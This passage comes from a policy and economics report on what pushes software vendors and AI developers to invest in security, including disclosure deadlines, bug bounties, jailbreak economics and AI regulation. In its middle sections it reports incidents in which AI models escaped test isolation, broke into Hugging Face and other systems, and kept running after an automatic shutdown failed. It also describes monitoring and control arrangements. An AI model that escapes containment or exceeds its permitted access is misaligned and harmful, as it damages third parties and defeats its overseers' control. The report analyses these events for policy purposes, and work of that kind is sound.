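These reports put less pressure on a manufacturer than a researcher's deadline does, because they go to authorities rather than the public. The manufacturer must also warn affected users, but it chooses the wording. It has no deadline for finishing a patch, since the 14 days start only once the fix exists. Until the duty to fix flaws without delay applies in December 2027, a slow manufacturer can meet every reporting deadline and leave the flaw unfixed. The reporting deadlines also start to run only when the manufacturer learns of an attack, which gives it a reason not to look hard for attacks.

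In 2023 more than fifty security experts objected to this part of the draft law, warning that a government store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and that officials might use the flaws themselves. The final Act lets the receiving team delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, and lets a manufacturer ask for limits on ENISA's copy. The danger is also smaller than for newly discovered flaws, because manufacturers only have to report flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

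### What each pressure needs in order to work

| Pressure | Best measurement | Strength of the evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for disclosure | Patches about 2.4 times as likely at any given moment | Fairly strong for speed of repair | Outsiders who can find flaws and publish them, and a vendor that can patch |
| Share prices | 0.6% fall in 1999–2004, no clear fall in 2014 | Weak | A listed vendor and news that surprises investors |
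| Breach-notification laws | 6.1% less identity theft | Moderate for theft, weak for security spending | Breaches that companies notice, and victims they can identify |
| Bug bounties | About a quarter of patched flaws in two browsers | Strong for finding flaws, weak for changing careless vendors | A vendor willing to pay and able to sort the reports |
| US purchasing rules | None | Very weak | A large buyer that checks what vendors promise |
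| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None yet | Too early to measure | Authorities with the staff and will to enforce it |

Several of these pressures depend on the CVE list, a public catalogue of flaws that the American non-profit MITRE runs. Since 1999 it has given a number to each publicly known flaw. When a warning cites that number, a company knows exactly what to look for on its computers, and a customer can see which vendor took longest to fix the same problem. That comparison made rivalry speed up patches in the earlier study by Arora, Forman and colleagues. The catalogue is also a public good that the market might not provide. The American government pays for it, and in April 2025 the government's contract with MITRE came within a day of running out.

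Publication also helps only if a patch can reach the people at risk. When a manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting a device, publishing a flaw in it mostly informs attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act's support period should make this less common, but owners can still fail to install updates, as WannaCry's victims did.

Disclosure also depends on the vendor being able to fix the flaw. It works well for a coding error that a few changed lines will remove, but less well for a weakness in a product's basic design, because a vendor can't rebuild the product within a 45-day or 90-day deadline. Pressure to design products safely has to come before release. Of the measures discussed here, the purchasing rules and the Cyber Resilience Act aim most directly at safe design, but they are also the two whose effects nobody has measured.

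## Incidents, customers and outside researchers as pressure on AI developers

Microsoft and Zoom put security first after public failures that hurt their customers, many of whom could switch to competitors. AI developers also had public failures in 2026, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models to improve its defences. But the best-known failure hurt another company rather than OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI had less reason to fear losing business over it.

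### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around that restriction and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. This was misalignment rather than an outside attack, but the defences that failed (isolation and monitoring) also help protect model weights from theft.

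OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first announcement that its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

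Hugging Face paid to detect and stop the intrusion, and was already reconstructing the attack when OpenAI contacted it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI paid for its own investigation, helped Hugging Face with its investigation and gave it access to OpenAI's models for cyberdefence. OpenAI's accounts of the incident do not mention compensation.

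OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the damage, but it used them in its products, not in these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack.

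OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since it wanted to measure the most its models could do, but that doesn't explain the missing monitoring. The company had concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier, and it trusted the isolation to hold. As with Anthropic's missing filters for contractors, customers were unlikely to complain about a safeguard missing from internal work.

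OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the company opened a security incident only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. It resumed the tests after making repairs. The leaders who handled the outage didn't understand the significance of what the team had seen in May. A company that responds mainly to its own losses might behave this way, but so might one with poor internal communication.

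Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. The criticism may have made OpenAI's report fuller, but by 24 July the company had promised to publish one.

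Other victims learned of intrusions only because the developer told them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies had not noticed the intrusions, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't complain, sue or warn others, so a developer that looks for and reports intrusions brings pressure on itself.

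### OpenAI's pauses and Microsoft's halt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy.

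OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so checking $100 million worth of model use would cost roughly $20 million. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is false.

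Part of the new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. TechSpot reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents, but stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

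During this second pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to limit unauthorised behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safety measures the company now takes at each stage of AI development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them in detail.

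| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation, monitoring of all use, automatic stop if the model gets online |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | The internet, staff messages and the company's source code | Tests of the model's behaviour, misuse filters, monitoring of all use |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | More tests, outside testers for the most capable models, searches for misuse across accounts |

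A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop the model. The 35 seconds don't include the time that staff need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

OpenAI tests the isolation of its training environment by having its strongest models try to break out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found new routes to the internet. It is better to find such routes in a test than in an incident, but finding them suggests that others may remain.

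These pauses resemble Microsoft's halt in 2002 in some ways, but they had different causes.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Worms that hurt customers, some of whom could switch | The Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's abilities | A model that got online during training |
| Work that stopped | New code for Windows | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
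| Length | Nearly two months | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Over $100 million | "Great cost", with no figure | A competitive cost, with no figure |
| Lasting change | A compulsory security process from 2004 | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring | Further blocks on internet access and more testing of the isolation |

OpenAI's pauses were shorter, but delay probably costs an AI developer more. At the rate of decline that Zhang and colleagues measured, a 25-day delay, the combined length of both pauses, would cost a leading model a little over a fifth of its lifetime revenue. OpenAI probably lost less, because the market was growing, some research continued and the company kept selling its existing products. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company describes the pause as costly in competition with other developers.

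Microsoft feared losing customers, whereas OpenAI said it paused because of the danger its own models posed. OpenAI also faced internal pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Employees can pressure a developer even when its customers are unaffected, and a developer short of skilled researchers has reason to listen to them. Lawsuits and a Senate investigation added outside pressure, but OpenAI's accounts don't show how much any of these pressures influenced its decisions.

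Some of the publicity came after the second pause had begun, so it can't have caused it. On 25 September, the day OpenAI announced the pause, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to the company had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and the department found no sign that the site had been affected. The report may still have made a quick restart harder to defend.

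Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow its example in August. It said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But after three incidents of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and suspended non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. Microsoft's halt occupied 8,500 engineers for almost two months, or roughly 1,400 engineer-years. Anthropic's 150 engineers would need more than nine years to do as much work, although Anthropic is much smaller and has fewer products to secure.

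Developers could reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing by doing it together. But when OpenAI's chief executive publicly backed Anthropic's call for a slowdown, that support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through another company's software, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached salary records and internal messages, so Anthropic's own employees were the most exposed. The intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

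Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed off the access the same day. It also said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

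The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly on how serious the intrusion was. The security startup benefits commercially if it looks serious, and Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. The intrusion is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, which it guards separately. But salary details and internal messages could help a spy decide which employee to bribe.

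A developer can reasonably forbid outside researchers from reading its employees' records, but criminals won't respect that limit. If a bug bounty excludes business software made by other companies, researchers can't test a route that attackers might use. The developer could hire testers to examine that software under contract, which would protect employees' privacy but let the developer control what the public learns.

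### How customers and investors might respond

OpenAI's customers had little direct reason to leave after the Hugging Face intrusion, which did not affect their data or the products they used. Demand was still strong about seven weeks after the company admitted its part in the intrusion. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity, Siddiqui reports.

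OpenAI may have felt pressure from customers despite strong demand. Demand for Zoom was soaring when it froze new features, but some large customers were leaving or threatening to leave. ChatGPT Pro is mainly a plan for individuals, whereas a bank can demand proof of better security in a private contract. Such demands could be common without the public hearing about them. The best evidence of this pressure would be the security terms in large customers' contracts before and after July, together with the number of customers who declined to renew.

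An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI may doubt that customers would pay more to protect strangers from its research models, or it may have avoided a price rise only because its rivals had not announced one. In either case, the company's owners bear the cost at first, unless it spends less on something else.

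Investors' reactions are hard to measure because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. Private investors usually value a company only when it raises money. By then, new models and revenue growth may have changed its value far more than a security incident did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that both companies were heading towards stock market listings in August.

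Listing on a stock exchange could make poor security more expensive for an AI developer. Shareholders can sue a company that misled them about a serious risk, and its share price can fall on the day of an incident. Telang and Wattal found that software companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.6% when a flaw in their products was disclosed. A fall of that size would take about $3 billion off the value of a $500 billion company, far more than Microsoft spent when it halted Windows development to work on security. But later research found no clear fall, and investors care about outsiders' losses only if they expect the company to pay for them or lose business.

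### What AI vendors let outsiders report

Outside researchers put pressure on software vendors by finding flaws and setting dates for publishing them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) searched websites and bug bounty platforms for the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies from Gartner's lists of AI products. It found policies for 168 of them. The other 96, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw.

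Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues analysed those policies in detail, and two of the researchers independently classified 100 passages to check that they agreed. The team then sorted all 264 companies into three groups.

| Group | Companies | How they treat reports of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (given as 16%, though 46 of 264 is 17%) | State which AI flaws they accept |
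| Silent | 115 (44%) | Don't discuss AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Reject reports of AI flaws or have no way to receive them |

Most companies in the restrictive group probably just lack a reporting channel, since 96 companies have none. A silent company may also accept a report of an AI flaw, but the finder can't know this in advance and may not know whether the company will pay, ignore the report or threaten to sue.

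The companies that build the models do better than the rest, with almost half mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other policies. The study measures what companies promise, not how they respond to reports. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported a weakness in several commercial language models, received little response and found that most providers had not fixed it at the time.

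Policies that discuss AI flaws accept some kinds much more readily than others.

| Type of flaw | Share of policies that accept it | Who usually loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% | The developer |
| Prompt injection | 71% | The customer |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% | Users or third parties |
| Jailbreaks | 27% | Third parties |
| Hallucinations (false statements by the model) | 17% | Users |

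The first four rows are consistent with vendors caring most about their own losses, then their customers' and then everyone else's. But hallucinations don't fit this pattern, because they harm paying customers, yet vendors accept reports of them least often. A simpler explanation is that vendors accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws and exclude those they don't know how to repair. Under either explanation, outsiders will have the least influence over jailbreaks.

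### Why jailbreaks fit software disclosure poorly

A publication deadline works when a vendor can fix a flaw in time and others can check the fix. Neither condition holds well for jailbreaks. The same jailbreak may fail nineteen times and succeed on the twentieth. Piao and colleagues point out that AI flaws often exploit systems that work by probability, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

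Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the developer retrains the model to cut this to 0.5%. The developer can truthfully report a 90% improvement, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the developer has fixed the flaw depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the attacker's account.

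A developer can also meet a disclosure deadline without removing the weakness. If a researcher threatens to publish a jailbreak, the developer can block that wording within hours, but a slightly different wording may still work. This makes it hard to compare how quickly AI developers respond, because they would first have to agree on which variants count as the same jailbreak. Software response times are easier to compare because vendors with the same numbered flaw can each show a patch that removes it.

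To prove that a jailbreak can get a model to help with a biological weapon, a researcher may have to obtain some of that help, which breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer might close the researcher's account, and the proof could be dangerous to publish. A policy that promises legal protection for reporting software flaws may not protect the researcher if it excludes jailbreaks.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by paying only for the most serious jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards against biological misuse. This restriction saves developers from paying for every small variation. The reward can also be worth a researcher's effort, since the UK AI Security Institute's testers sometimes needed only several hours to find a universal jailbreak.

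OpenAI required participants in its biological bug bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense when the details could help someone build a weapon, but it also stops researchers from pressuring a developer by threatening to publish. A trusted outside body could receive the same reports and publish how long each developer took to respond, without revealing how the jailbreaks work.

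## Government rules and outside audits for AI developers

A developer can refuse to let outsiders check how it protects its model weights, but governments can require access. Few had done so by February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

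A penalty changes a developer's decision only if it makes refusing more expensive than complying. In the earlier SL4 example, which uses invented figures, stronger security cost the developer $700 million through delay and saved it $250 million in expected losses. A rule would have to make refusing about $450 million more expensive on average. That amount would be smaller if the rule applied to every leading developer.

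### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty, requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must also reduce the risk of serious misuse, including through jailbreaks, and report serious incidents.

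The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring. Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect powers over general-purpose models.

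The EU AI Act doesn't define adequate security. A code of practice gives more detail, but developers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act.

A company that signs the code must protect its models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout their lifecycle. It must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop, and the required measures depend on this goal, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer should expect. This minimum is close to SL3. Anthropic's decision to treat sophisticated insiders as out of scope may therefore be hard to defend, while a developer could more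 easily justify leaving out foreign intelligence services.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would then gain little. Developers must protect any other model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This matters for old models that no longer earn much but could still help a criminal.

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion can be fined at most $600 million. The chance of that fine would have to be at least 75% to close the $450 million gap. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a 30% chance of the maximum fine would be enough. Losing the European market could be a stronger threat. If Europe brought in a fifth of the $10 billion profit in the example, a 23% chance of losing it would outweigh the gap. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could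 "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office started with milder measures. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered security as well as safety and copyright (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

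It's doubtful whether the office has enough people to check the answers. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. If so, the duty to report serious incidents had given regulators no early warning.

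The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses can complain about a developer's cybersecurity. Whistleblowers are likely to be more useful for weight security, because employees, unlike customers, can see who has access to the weights.

### State laws and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security.

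The word "unreleased" leaves a gap, because a thief can also steal the weights of a model that is already on sale. Developers must report a theft to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that discovers spies have copied its weights may not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. It requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office to oversee these developers.

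| Law | Security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection of the most capable models and their infrastructure | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | State attorney general; the emergency services office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
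| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services; state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

The state penalties are far too small to close a gap of $450 million. The frameworks that developers publish may matter more. If a developer promises two-person approval for access to its weights and doesn't require it, the attorney general has a clear case, and someone suing over a theft has evidence that the developer knew what precautions to take. This legal risk also gives developers a reason to promise little, as was true of the software statements that American agencies used to collect.

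Mills reports that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost a developer up to $91 million. Five at once would cost up to $456 million, just enough to close the gap.

Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, argues that developing the most advanced models is clearly interstate commerce and calls for one federal law to replace the states' rules. One law would be cheaper to follow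 than fifty, but its effect on security would depend on what it required. A federal law that only cancelled SB 53 and RAISE would leave developers with less reason to protect their weights.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that set up a framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The access period lasts up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser.

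The objections are understandable because, at the rate of decline Zhang and colleagues measured, a 90-day delay would cost a leading model nearly 60% of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size, compared with about a quarter for a 30-day delay. Developers could avoid much of that cost if the government tested a model while they were still finishing it.

One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But in September a coalition was still asking the White House to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the reviews covered how developers store their weights.

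### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

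The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for their controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to convene the board committee by the same day. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

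All of this is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no fine for a company that breaks its promise, but regulators might treat a false public claim about its audits as deceptive, as the FTC did with Zoom's claims about encryption.

The accord covers only part of AI model security. Its controls deal with what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and with models that break into other systems, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). "Cybersecurity" here means attacks that a model might help with or carry out. The description of the controls doesn't mention theft of weights, distillation or prompt injection. An auditor could do everything the accord asks without finding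 out who can copy the weights, though better isolation of models would also help prevent theft.

Each company also chooses its own auditor, which creates the incentive that weakened the Common Criteria. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to check payment-card security. Some tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses got certificates.

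Outside checks usually find more security problems than companies admit. Mitch and colleagues report that the US health department at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess their own data protection. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures. The Defense Department also let its contractors vouch for their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multi-factor authentication. It now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

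The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is weaker than the accord. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could help against copiers who move from one developer to the next, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

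### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of these promises to become law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading developers. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could check directly how it guards its weights, if the law gave them that task.

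Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could gain from some of its chief executive's proposals. If assessments and testing cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million.

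The waiting period, by contrast, would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up, so a leading developer would have little selfish reason to propose it unless it expected to fall behind. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the fixed costs than against the plan as a whole. Lawmakers could remove much of those costs by paying for the tests.

### Four ways to organise the rules

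Mitch and colleagues used the seven American schemes they studied to develop four approaches for AI.

The strictest of the four approaches is government-enforced standards. A new institute in the Commerce Department would register high-risk models, approve each developer's security plan, carry out inspections and have government hackers test the defences. It could fine developers or suspend their operations. Under the second approach, developers would need authorisation to sell AI to federal agencies, much as cloud companies already do. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify its members after outside audits and publish the results. Under the fourth, developers would regulate themselves, but the government would help by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and testing defences.

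The table compares them against the causes of underinvestment discussed so far. The ratings are inferences from how each approach would work.

| Approach | Harm to outsiders | Buyers can't judge security | Haste | Firms that can't pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | Strong, because the duty doesn't depend on who bears the loss | Good, if inspectors publish failures | Strong, because rivals face the same delay | Strong, because inspectors act before any harm |
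| Federal authorisation | Limited by the value of federal sales | Good, because other buyers can see who passed | Weak | Only for firms that want federal sales |
| Industry consortium | Weak | Good, if the auditors are strict | Weak unless all leading developers join | Weak |
| Supported self-regulation | Weak | Developers learn about their flaws, buyers learn little | Slight | None |

In the earlier example, a developer would adopt SL4 to win federal authorisation if that business added at least $450 million in profit. Under supported self-regulation, government help would have to cut the delay SL4 causes to the model from seven days to two and a half. Help on that scale seems unlikely, but government support could make cheaper measures worthwhile.

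An industry consortium worked for payment cards partly because a shop that ignores the card networks' rules can lose the ability to take cards. AI developers don't depend on one another in this way. Cloud platforms might be able to enforce similar rules by refusing to host uncertified models, though some also build their own models. America's electricity companies set voluntary standards for years, but some didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave their industry body the power to punish violations.

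Enforced standards are best suited to harms that fall on outsiders, such as those from jailbreaks and stolen weights. Prompt injection mostly hurts paying customers, so certification may be enough for it. Mitch and colleagues also rate enforced standards highest for security, but find that they burden the industry most. They couldn't establish which of the seven schemes had produced the best security, because the organisations covered publish little about their security.

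Passing a law doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. The office that enforces American health privacy rules covers more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and breaches rose. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. There are far fewer leading AI developers to inspect, but inspectors who understand both AI and foreign espionage are scarce, and the developers want to hire them too.

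### The case against rules

Lawmakers usually exempt small firms from rules that would burden them. California, for example, does not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework. Such exemptions protect competition, but they can cover firms that have too little money to pay damages, which are the firms liability deters least. A threshold based on what the model can do would avoid this problem, though regulators would have to test models to know whom the law covers.

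Standards also go out of date. American regulators did not update their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Rules that set a goal, such as stopping criminal syndicates, last longer than detailed rules, but inspectors then have to judge whether a developer has met the goal. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises that developers will often need at least the "state of the art", a standard that rises as security improves. However, a developer that invents a better but expensive control may raise the standard it has to meet, which discourages developers from inventing such controls.

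Whether security rules help foreign rivals depends on which kind of security they require. The EU's rules cover any company that sells there, including Chinese ones, but a developer can avoid them by staying out of Europe, and American state laws reach even fewer foreign rivals. A rule that delays an American model by a week therefore gives competitors it doesn't cover a week to catch up. But a competitor that steals the model's weights gets the whole model at once, so strict protection of weights can preserve a country's lead even though it can also slow that country's developers.

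The objection is stronger for safeguards against misuse, because criminals can use open-weight models instead. Rules for hosted models therefore reduce harm only to the extent that those models are more capable than the ones anyone can download. Regulators could require developers to test open-weight models before publishing them, but a developer in a country without such a rule can still publish an untested model.
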